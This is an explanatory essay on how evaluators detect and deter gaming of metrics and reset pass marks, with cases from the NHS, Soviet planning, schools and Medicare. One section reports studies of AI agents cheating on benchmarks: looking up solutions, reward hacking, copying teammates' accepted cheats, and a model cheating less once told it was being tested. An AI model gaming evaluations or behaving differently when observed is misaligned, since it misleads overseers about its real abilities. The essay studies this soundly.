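Close inspection costs the most, but it can show what happened in a case. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which checked NHS spending in England, made spot checks of waiting-list data at 41 trusts. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts (46 per cent) and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three (7 per cent). The 46 per cent figure is not a gaming rate, because some errors make a trust look worse. Inspectors should therefore record whether each error makes the trust look better or worse, since honest mistakes should go in both directions.

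Suppose the certifier picks eight of its forty firms at random, inspects them thoroughly and finds no gaming. If a share p of firms are gaming, each inspection has a 1 − p chance of landing on an honest firm, and n inspections all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest gaming rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

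| Random inspections, all clean | Gaming rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Eight clean inspections are therefore consistent with nearly a third of firms gaming. Eight inspections every quarter make 32 in a year, and if all are clean, the upper limit on the average rate falls to about 9 per cent. With more than about twenty clean inspections, 3 divided by the number of inspections is close to this limit.

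The formula assumes a large population. With only forty firms, the limit after eight clean inspections is slightly lower, at 11 gaming firms, or 28 per cent. The formula also assumes that inspections always detect gaming. If inspectors spot only half of the gaming they look at, the limits double, to 62 per cent for eight inspections and 18 per cent for 32.

A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the gaming rate, even when it includes some gaming firms. If two of eight sampled firms are gaming, the estimated rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 65 per cent. If eight of 32 are gaming, the estimate is the same, but the interval is 11 to 43 per cent.

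These calculations hold only if the certifier chooses firms at random. Suppose ten of the forty are gaming, and the certifier inspects the eight with the most customer complaints. If six of those are gaming, it finds a rate of 75 per cent when the true rate is 25 per cent. Following complaints is a good way to catch offenders, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common gaming is. If the certifier inspects only volunteers, it may find no gaming. Random selection removes the bias because a firm's chance of inspection doesn't depend on whether it games. The chances can differ between firms, as long as the certifier knows them and weights the results accordingly.

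In the NHS studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed. They do not estimate an overall rate, because most of the evidence emerged haphazardly, through particular inquiries or anecdotes. Nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings, although the trusts being rated supplied much of it. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that ministers had little wish to fill it, since an audit might have spoiled their success stories.

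### How much of the English improvement was real

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the service. The National Audit Office found that shorter stays had also made patients more satisfied.

Ambulance trusts had had an eight-minute response target since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some still met it for only 40 per cent of the most urgent calls. In 2002–03 it became a key target for their star ratings, and by the end of that year the worst trust met it for nearly 70 per cent. Recording calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking under eight might raise a trust's figure by several points, but probably not by thirty. Other tactics could have added to the rise. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent at some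 trusts to over 50 per cent at others. Critics also alleged that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would shorten the average response time but make rural patients wait longer.

Waiting lists for planned hospital admission provide the best test, because the rest of the United Kingdom can serve as a comparison group. At the end of March 2003, these were the shares of patients on the list who had waited more than 12 months:

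| Country | Waiting more than 12 months |
|---|---|
| England | almost none |
| Scotland | 10% |
| Wales | 16% |
| Northern Ireland | 22% |

England's figures had improved sharply since the ratings began, while those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland generally had not. All four countries had tax-funded health services with a common origin, so a UK-wide trend can't easily explain the difference.

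Misreporting probably can't explain most of the gap either. Suppose that without the ratings, 10 per cent of English patients would have waited over a year, as in Scotland, and that these long waits were spread evenly across trusts. If 7 per cent of trusts had hidden all their long waits, the national figure would have fallen only from 10 to 9.3 per cent. The share of trusts could be higher if some manipulation went undetected, but nearly all trusts would have had to hide their long waits to account for the whole gap.

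Bevan and Hood are more cautious, concluding that nobody knows how far the improvements were genuine or how far losses in unmeasured care offset them. The comparison with the other countries is strong evidence that patients waited less for admission. But it can't show whether patients were better off overall, because the eye patients who lost their sight don't appear in any waiting-time figure.

### Measured rates of gaming in AI tests

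AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, leave a complete log of each attempt, so an evaluator can inspect every case instead of a sample. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) did this for the security company Dreadnode in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 AI models on 23 security puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark, under three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 logs. An AI judge read each log, a program searched for signs the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers then excluded one model's faulty run, leaving 1,495 logs.

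| Instructions | Passes | Passes involving cheating | Puzzles solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Mild warning | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Strict warning | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

Without a warning, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and the other passed no puzzles. Nearly all of this cheating involved looking up published solutions online, which the instructions had not forbidden. "Cheating" is therefore a harsh word for it, but it is still gaming, because finding an answer online doesn't demonstrate the skill the puzzle measures.

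Warnings cut web cheating from 161 cases to 25, but other cheating rose from 15 to 20. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a blog post on the study, reported that warnings backfired on four models. The full paper treats such increases as chance variation, which is the safer reading because each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions.

Kouremetis and colleagues argue that evaluators should count only clean passes, and that by this standard some scores were inflated up to fivefold. This overcorrects, because a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. The last column of the table suggests that many could. Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, 11 of them by cheating. With the mild warning, it passed 20, all cleanly. Across all models, the pass rate without a warning was 41.5 per cent, which is 15 points above the clean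 rate in the same runs but only 5 to 7 points above the clean rates with warnings. The gap of 5 to 7 points is a better guide to how far the original scores overstated ability.

Earlier estimates for Cybench were far lower. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found cheating in about 0.3 per cent of logs, and another study that found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4 per cent). They attribute the difference partly to their broader definition, which also counts failed attempts to cheat, and partly to warnings that other evaluations may include by default. The denominator matters too, because cheating will usually make up a smaller share of all logs than of successful attempts if most attempts fail.

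Cheating rates also vary widely between tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on its general tasks and in more than 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models, rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

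How often agents game a metric can depend more on their surroundings than on the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents working in groups. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. A gaming rate therefore means little without a description of the task, the instructions and what the agents had already seen.

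### Do the newest models cheat less?

Press coverage in early December 2026, including Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent.

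Faisal (2026) gives more of the results in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. The claim therefore covers only two developers rather than new models in general.

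Comparing these numbers with Dreadnode's 37.1 per cent doesn't measure progress, because the tasks and models differ. Comparing models from one developer on Gray Swan's test is fairer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8 per cent). That looks like a real decline on these scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

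A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan had measured the same rate for both models.

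The same post shows how inspection can go wrong. At first, peralice thought the automatic grader was flagging honest runs by Fable 5.2, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded fine. But the code used different numbers from those in the descriptions. Inspectors need to check the work itself, not only the description of it.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure how well AI models write software. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how scores soon became a regular part of product launches and purchasing decisions.

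On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details missing from the bug report, so a correct fix could fail.

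That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard to pass, and flawed tests make tasks harder to pass. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500. If the engineers judged correctly, the true share is at least that high, but we would need a random sample of the other 362 tasks to estimate how much higher.

OpenAI's other evidence suggested that models had seen some of the tasks or their fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a feature that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the task. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or wording from the task description.

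This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. The two faults make each other worse, because remembering the original fix helps most on the worst tasks. When a hidden test requires a detail the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the fix can pass while a better programmer fails.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI audited it too, and in July 2026 withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of all the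 tasks were broken.

If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80 per cent must have passed some broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and such a pass is easy to mistake for skill. On others, a model would have had to guess or remember what the tests required. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish which tasks it had judged broken in either benchmark, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

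## Resetting the threshold between rounds

When a pass mark no longer separates good from bad, an evaluator can retire the whole test, as OpenAI did, but keeping the test and moving the mark takes less work. Resetting a threshold based on new evidence is the simplest kind of *recalibration*, which can also mean changing the mix of tasks.

### What a new pass mark can repair

Moving a pass mark changes how many firms pass but not how they rank, so it helps only while the scores still rank firms roughly by true quality. Suppose all forty of the certifier's firms now score between 82 and 96 through real improvement. Every firm passes at a mark of 80, so the certificate no longer distinguishes between them. Raising the mark to 90 would make it informative again.

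A new threshold can also correct for inflated scores, but only if the certifier knows the size of the inflation and it is the same for everyone. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues retested came close to meeting these conditions. Lowering the threshold by about 12 points for the new images would have passed mostly the same models.

Changing the pass mark cannot fix a metric that no longer measures the goal. Once firms have tuned their systems to the 100 known questions, a firm with poor service may score 97 and one with good service 91. Before moving the mark, the certifier can give some of the firms fresh questions and check whether those that scored highest on the old questions also score highest on the new ones. If they don't, the certifier needs a different test.

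Recalibration also works less well near the top of the scale, where the threshold can't rise much further. If every firm's true score is about 98, luck alone moves a result on 100 questions by about 1.4 points either way, so a threshold of 98 would mostly separate lucky firms from unlucky ones.

### Crowding and holding back

Soviet planners set production targets for state enterprises for about sixty years. Bevan and Hood use this experience to describe two side effects of targets. One is the *threshold effect*, in which results crowd at the target. Producers below the target have a reason to improve, but those above it can let their performance slip to the target without penalty. A producer with excellent results and a few failures may fare worse than a mediocre one that just reaches the target every time.

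*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) describes a pay formula that encouraged factories to keep their output close to the target. Under the old Soviet incentive scheme, a factory lost more for each unit below its target than it earned for each unit above it.

The *ratchet effect* arises when planners base next year's target on this year's output. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs have a reason to hold back, because a very good year raises the next target. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's summary from 1958: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Managers can also persuade planners to set an easy target. Bevan and Hood cite a claim that this happened with several of the British government's public spending targets after 1998.

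An evaluator who tries to reduce one of these effects tends to make the other worse. With a uniform pass mark of 80, a firm that could score 95 has no reason to score above 80. The certifier could instead set each firm's target 2 points above its last score, but that firm would then do better to score 82, 84 and 86 in successive quarters than to score 95 immediately.

Bevan and Hood are right about the choice between those two kinds of target, but an evaluator has other options. Results crowd around a single score because the reward jumps there, and the evaluator can remove the jump by making the reward rise steadily with the score. Firms hold back because their own results determine their targets, so the evaluator can base each firm's target on something other than that firm's results.

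### How much incentive a ratchet leaves

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a factory that weighs a bonus now against higher targets later. The factory earns a bonus of b for each unit above its target. After each round, the planner moves the target a fraction λ of the way from its old level to the latest result. The factory discounts future money at a rate of r per round.

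If the factory produces one extra unit in this round only, it earns b now, and the next target rises by λ. When output returns to normal, the target drifts back down, so two rounds later it is still λ(1 − λ) higher, then λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Each unit on the target costs the factory b in lost bonus. In today's money, the total rise in later targets is

λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + r)³ + … = λ/(r + λ)

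The factory's net gain from the extra unit is therefore

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ)

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, one sixth of the incentive remains, so a factory with a bonus of 6 roubles a unit behaves as if the bonus were 1 rouble. Without discounting, each extra unit produced raises later thresholds by exactly one unit in total, so no incentive remains. The factory in effect repays the bonus later and gains only by having the money early.

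Frequent resets are therefore especially damaging. An r of 0.1 a year is about 0.025 a quarter, so a target that moves halfway to the latest result every quarter leaves about 5 per cent of the incentive.

Staff turnover has the opposite effect. If managers have a 20 per cent chance of leaving before each new round and don't care what happens after they leave, they value next year's bonus at 73 per cent (0.8/1.1) of this year's. That is equivalent to an r of 0.375, which leaves 43 per cent of the incentive when λ is 0.5.

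### Planners who cannot bind themselves

In Weitzman's model, the factory knows how its target will respond to its output. Freixas and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that planners make no promises about future targets and do what seems best at the time. In their main model, a planner deals with a factory for two years without knowing whether its productivity is high or low. Each year the planner offers a bonus per unit of output, combined with a fixed payment or charge.

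A numerical version of one of their examples shows why a productive factory might hide its productivity. Suppose the bonus is 1 per unit, and a low-productivity factory does best by making 100 units and a high-productivity one by making 150. The planner sets a fixed charge that lets the low-productivity factory just break even, which leaves the high-productivity one a profit of 25. If the high-productivity factory makes 150 units in the first year, the planner learns its productivity and raises the charge until its second-year profit is zero. If it makes only 100, it gives up about 8 in the first year, but the charge stays the same and it earns the full 25 in the second. Its total profit over the two years is about 42 if it hides its productivity and 25 if it doesn't.

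Freixas and colleagues prove that whether productive factories hide their productivity depends on what hiding costs them now compared with what it saves them later. They always hide if the cost is relatively low, sometimes hide if it is intermediate, and never hide if it is high. The planner can raise the cost of hiding by paying a higher bonus in the first year. In the example, if the second-year bonus stayed at 1, the first-year bonus would have to be about 1.7 to stop the productive factory from hiding. In some cases the planner does best by setting first-year terms so demanding that low-productivity factories produce nothing, even though the planner would want them to operate if there were only one year.

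Soviet planners later tried asking factories to choose their own targets. Suppose a factory earns 2 for each unit of the target it announces and 1 for each unit above it, but loses 3 for each unit it falls short. A factory that expects to make 110 units gets 220 if it announces 110, but only 210 if it announces 100 or 120. If the scheme runs for only one year, the factory does best by announcing what it expects to make. Freixas and colleagues find that the ratchet effect returns when the scheme runs for several years, because an honest announcement also reveals what the factory can do.

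The planner would always do at least as well by committing to future terms in advance. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners generally don't:

- A planner who is free to write the scheme is also free to rewrite it.
- A successor may not feel bound by it.
- A long-term plan for many factories is expensive to design.
- New information will arrive, and a binding plan would have to specify in advance how to respond to it.

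These reasons apply to most evaluators. If the certifier promises not to raise the pass mark after a good year, firms will still hold back unless something makes the promise hard to break, such as a contract or a regulation.

### Evidence from schools, companies and experiments

Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tested for a ratchet effect in North Carolina, which judged schools by how much their pupils improved on earlier scores. Under such a scheme, a high score this year raises the standard for the same pupils next year. A school that will keep those pupils for several more years has to meet the higher standard itself, but if the pupils are about to leave, their next school has to meet it.

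Macartney compared schools that covered different ranges of grades and found that those that kept pupils for fewer years distorted their teaching less, as the ratchet effect predicts. A general dislike of the scheme or a poor test would not explain this difference, so it is good evidence for the effect. It also shows that measuring progress instead of raw scores, though fairer to schools with disadvantaged pupils, gives schools a reason to distort their teaching.

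Company data are harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect*, based on annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, finds strong evidence that companies raise targets after good results. But its model shows that the tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet effect where none existed. A manager who has improved may find a higher target no harder to reach, so researchers need to ask whether good results make later targets feel more difficult.

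People can also escape a ratchet if they can leave for a competitor. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial when workers and firms were tied to each other, but almost disappeared in a competitive labour market, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. An employer who raises the requirements after a good year risks losing the worker to a rival, whereas a certifier with a monopoly or a national regulator doesn't face that pressure.

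### When gamed scores set the next mark

When a threshold is based on recent scores, gaming that raises those scores also raises the threshold. Suppose twenty of the forty firms tune their systems and gain 10 points each, while the other twenty stay honest. The mean score rises by 5. If the threshold follows the mean, it rises from 80 to 85.

An honest firm with a score of 83 now fails. A tuned firm with a true score of 76 scores 86 and passes. The certifier has corrected for the average inflation of 5 points, but half the firms had inflated their scores by 10 points and the other half had not inflated theirs at all.

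The reset also strengthens the incentive to game. If the extra 5 points cost an honest firm another 2 units a quarter, its net gain from the certificate falls from 4 to 2. A tuned firm still nets 8, so the gaming rent rises from 4 to 6. If the honest firms respond by tuning too, the mean rises another 5 points and the mark reaches 90.

### Refitting a rule to the behaviour it causes

Each reset changes how firms behave, and their behaviour produces the data for the next reset. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process settles. In their model, an evaluator fits a rule to the latest data, people respond to the rule, and the evaluator refits it. A rule is *stable* if refitting it to the behaviour it causes leaves it unchanged.

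Repeated refitting converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. γ is the least that the evaluator's error curve bends around its lowest point, so a high γ means that error rises quickly as the rule moves away from the best one. β limits how fast the curve's slope can change when the rule or the data change. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ.

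A certifier that minimises squared error sets its mark at the mean score. In that case γ and β are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that raising the mark by one point must raise scores by less than one point on average.

Suppose a mark of 80 produces a mean score of 85, and each extra point on the mark raises the mean by half a point. If each quarter's mark is set to the previous quarter's mean, the mark rises from 80 to 85, 87.5 and 88.75, and eventually settles at 90. But if firms use tuning to match every rise in full and always score 2 points above the mark, the mark climbs by 2 points a quarter until it reaches 100.

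A sudden change in behaviour can prevent the process from settling. Suppose firms score 95 whenever the mark is below 90, but give up and score 60 when it is 90 or more. The mark then alternates between 95 and 60 forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, and prove that convergence can fail if any one of their conditions is missing.

An evaluator can reduce overshooting by using more history. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that refitting on data from several past rounds converges for a broader class of problems, and they observed faster convergence in simulations. The certifier could, for example, average the last four quarters. If the mark climbs because firms match every rise, averaging would slow the climb but wouldn't stop it.

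A stable rule may not be a good one, even for prediction. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the natural bias and the response to the forecast are both 0.2, refitting settles on a forecast strength of 0.25, but 0.33 would give the smallest error. Refitting misses the best value because it treats the latest behaviour as fixed, without allowing for how the new rule will change it. The gap is small if people respond only weakly to the rule.

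Accurate prediction may also be the wrong aim. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's forecasts could stabilize and fit its data well while its lending policy harmed its customers. Similarly, if all forty firms tune their systems to score 95 and the certifier's mark settles at 95, the rule is stable but the certificate is worthless.

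### Ways to choose the next threshold

The simplest way to weaken a ratchet is to base each firm's threshold on other firms' results. The economist Andrei Shleifer called this *yardstick competition* in 1985. He proposed that regulators base the price a monopoly may charge on the costs of similar firms elsewhere, so a firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings.

The certifier could likewise set each firm's threshold from the scores of the other 39. Including the firm's own score would do little harm, because one extra point raises the mean of all 40 scores by only a fortieth of a point.

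The table shows Weitzman's reasoning applied to several designs, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a round and a reward for each point above the target.

| How the target responds | Share of the incentive left |
|---|---|
| Moves all the way to the firm's last result | 9% |
| Moves halfway to the firm's last result | 17% |
| Moves a tenth of the way to the firm's last result | 50% |
| Stays fixed for four rounds, then resets to the firm's average over them | 21–40% |
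| Moves halfway to the mean of forty firms | 98% |
| Ignores the firm's own results | 100% |

Some field evidence supports comparing peers when setting targets. The business school IESE (2015) describes a five-year study of a company with hundreds of branches, in which targets worked best when they accounted for how employees in similar roles had performed.

But yardsticks work badly if firms face different conditions, for example if one gets simple customer queries and another gets difficult ones. Firms could also agree to hold back. And a yardstick doesn't protect against gaming, since the twenty tuned firms raise the mark for everyone else.

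An outside anchor protects against gaming if firms can't influence it. The certifier might give eight randomly chosen firms a fresh set of questions each quarter and adjust the mark by the average gap between their official and fresh scores. The estimated gap would have a standard error of at least 2 points, so the certifier should not react to small changes. Like any uniform correction, the adjustment also penalises honest firms by as many points as tuned ones. Anchoring the mark to the true goal is better still. For example, the certifier could set it at the score firms typically reach when 90 per cent of their customers report that their problem was solved.

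A fixed calendar publishes the thresholds several rounds ahead, such as 80 this year, 82 next year and 84 the year after. Firms can plan, and a good result doesn't change the thresholds until the calendar runs out. The evaluator should not then base the next calendar on the last round alone. If a four-year target resets to the final year's result, one extra unit in that year earns one bonus but costs about 3.2 bonuses over the next four years, so firms would deliberately underperform that year. Using the average of all four years avoids this, as the table shows.

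Capping how far the pass mark can move at each reset limits the damage from a bad one. With a cap of 2 points a quarter, the 5-point rise that tuning caused would take three quarters to feed fully into the pass mark, which gives the certifier time to investigate. In the example where firms give up at 90, a cap of 5 points would shrink the swings from 35 points to 5. But a cap also delays justified corrections, and it slows but doesn't stop a pass mark that is moving in the wrong direction.

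### Medicare's yearly cut points

The US government combines several of these designs in its ratings of private Medicare plans. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. More than 35 million of them, over half of those eligible, are in private plans called Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, rates each plan contract from one to five stars every year.

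CMS rates a contract that includes drug coverage on up to 43 measures, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026). It uses thresholds called cut points to convert the score on each measure into stars. The 2027 ratings affect bonus payments in 2028. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that bonuses totaled at least $12.7 billion the year before, and that half a star can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to one plan. Insurers care most about reaching four stars, which brings higher bonuses.

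The method is in federal regulations. eCFR's *Calculation of Star Ratings* gives the current version for drug coverage, and FindLaw reproduces matching provisions for health coverage. For most measures, CMS works as follows:

1. It removes extreme scores from the current year's data.
2. It uses a clustering algorithm to sort the remaining scores into five groups, so that scores within a group are close together and the groups are far apart. The boundaries become the cut points.
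3. It limits each cut point's movement from the previous year to 5 percentage points. Measures in their first three years are exempt.

Patient survey ratings use a separate method based on percentiles and statistical significance tests. For instance, five stars requires an average that is at or above the 80th percentile and significantly better than the national average.

This is yardstick competition with a limit on how far the cut points can move each year. CMS calculates them from the same year's results, so plans don't know the exact mark while they are working towards it, and stopping just above last year's is risky. The cap reduces that uncertainty. If last year's four-star cut point was 80, a plan that scores 85 is sure of four stars on that measure, but one that scores 82 isn't.

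Cut points have mostly risen. Wakely's actuarial analysis, *Pointing the Way* (2025), found that 63 per cent of the four-star cut points became harder to reach for 2026. It attributes their record levels to real improvement combined with the cap and the removal of outliers. For 2027, Healthcare Dive reported that about half of all cut points became harder to reach, a third were unchanged and 17 per cent became easier. *Humana soars, Alignment plummets in 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) found that ratings then slipped overall.

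Some of the changes were larger than the cap. The cut points for colorectal cancer screening rose by 4 to 11 points, and those for kidney checks in people with diabetes by 7 to 10. CMS had redefined the screening measure and treated it as new, which exempts it from the cap. The kidney measure was probably exempt for a similar reason. The exemption is sensible, since early scores on a new measure are a poor guide to what plans can achieve, but it means the cap doesn't protect plans from large increases on the measures they have the least experience with.

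Scores can rise without better care. A consultant told Healthcare Dive that many clinical thresholds were going up because plans were investing more in data collection, which helps them track members' health. That may lead to better treatment, but a plan can also raise its score by finding records of tests its members had already had. Where this happens, the thresholds rise without a matching gain in health, and plans with weaker data systems lose stars even if their care is just as good. Healthcare Dive also cites research suggesting that the programme does not improve plan quality.

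The ratings also have a ratchet effect. CMS scores each contract on its improvement and gives that measure a weight of 5, the highest of any, compared with 3 for health outcomes. An unusually good year therefore makes it harder for a contract to earn a high improvement score the next year. CMS softens this only for contracts that earn at least four stars without the improvement measure, which receive the higher of their overall ratings with and without it.

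CMS also drops measures when a new cut point would no longer help. In April 2026, its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* removed eleven, partly because some of them barely distinguished one plan from another, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *CMS makes structural changes to star ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. CMS has also considered replacing clustering with percentile cut-offs, according to Baltimore Health Analytics' *CMS 2027 MA Advance Notice Analysis*. Percentiles would be easier to understand, but they would fix the share of contracts at each star level, so an improvement across the industry would not earn any contract an extra star.

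Writing the method into regulations should make it more credible than a planner's promise, because CMS must propose changes publicly before adopting them. Even so, insurers can't rely on it for long. In May 2026 a judge ruled that the ratings included unlawful metrics, and CMS appealed while recalculating the scores. In November it proposed a further overhaul that would cut bonus payments by $100 billion (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*). More lawsuits are almost certain. An insurer deciding how much to spend on quality now knows that its cut points on established measures can move by only 5 points a year, but it doesn't know which measures will count or how much a fourth star will be worth.

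## Varying and withholding what is tested

Medicare's insurers face uncertainty because of lawsuits and rule changes, but an evaluator can also create uncertainty on purpose by hiding which questions it will ask or how much each part of the test will count. A firm that can't predict the test gains less from preparing for only part of it, but it also bears more risk and has a harder time checking whether the evaluator has been fair.

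In 1830, Jeremy Bentham wanted civil service examiners to conceal which parts of a subject they would test, to make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes Bentham and works out when his advice is sound.

### A coin toss between two tasks

Suppose the certifier pays each firm a bonus based on its scores for speed and accuracy, both of which customers need. Each firm finds one of them cheaper to improve, and only the firm knows which.

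If the certifier rewards the two scores equally, each firm works only on the task it finds easier. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't solve this, because the contract that pays extra for accuracy, meant for firms that find accuracy harder, appeals most to firms that find it easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts in which pay rises linearly with each score can get both kinds of firm to work on both tasks.

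Now suppose the certifier announces that it will toss a coin after the firms have done their work, and pay for speed alone or accuracy alone. A firm that worked only on speed would get either a large bonus or nothing. If it dislikes risk, it will hedge by working on both. When it does, the gap between its effort on the cheap task and on the expensive one is

ln λ / (rβ)

λ is the cost of a unit of effort on the expensive task divided by its cost on the cheap task, r is the firm's aversion to risk, and β is the bonus per point. If λ = 1.2, rβ = 0.022, and the firm's total effort costs as much as 100 units of work on the cheap task, the firm puts 50 units into the cheap task and 42 into the expensive one. With a tenth of that risk aversion, it puts 91 units into the cheap task and 8 into the expensive one. A firm that is indifferent to risk puts all 100 units into the cheap task, as it would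 under a published rule.

The certifier has to pay firms more to accept the extra risk. In this example, the coin toss adds little to that pay because the first firm has hedged almost completely. More of the extra pay is needed because the firm's bonus depends on one noisy score instead of two. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the certifier pays about 2.4 times as much compensation for measurement error as it would if it rewarded both scores equally for the same total effort.

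Hiding the weights is a mistake if the certifier already knows which task each firm finds cheaper, if firms barely mind risk, or if balanced effort isn't worth the cost. Hiding them works best when the two tasks cost nearly the same, firms strongly dislike risk, customers badly need both tasks done, and the scores are precise or tend to err in the same direction. In extreme versions of these favourable cases, the certifier does almost as well as if it knew every firm's costs.

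Ederer and colleagues consider only simple pay formulas. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published contract could outperform the coin toss, so their case for opacity depends on such contracts being too hard to write and understand. It also depends on risk aversion, which varies between firms. A small firm whose main client insists on the certificate will hedge, but a large company with certificates in dozens of markets has less reason to, because it can absorb one bad toss.

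### When announcing the questions is better

The certifier in that example can measure everything it cares about, but most tests cover only a small part of a subject. When a test does, keeping the topics secret can work even on people who don't mind risk. Ederer and colleagues contrast their model with Edward Lazear's 2006 analysis of high-stakes testing, in which the examiner can test only a limited number of topics.

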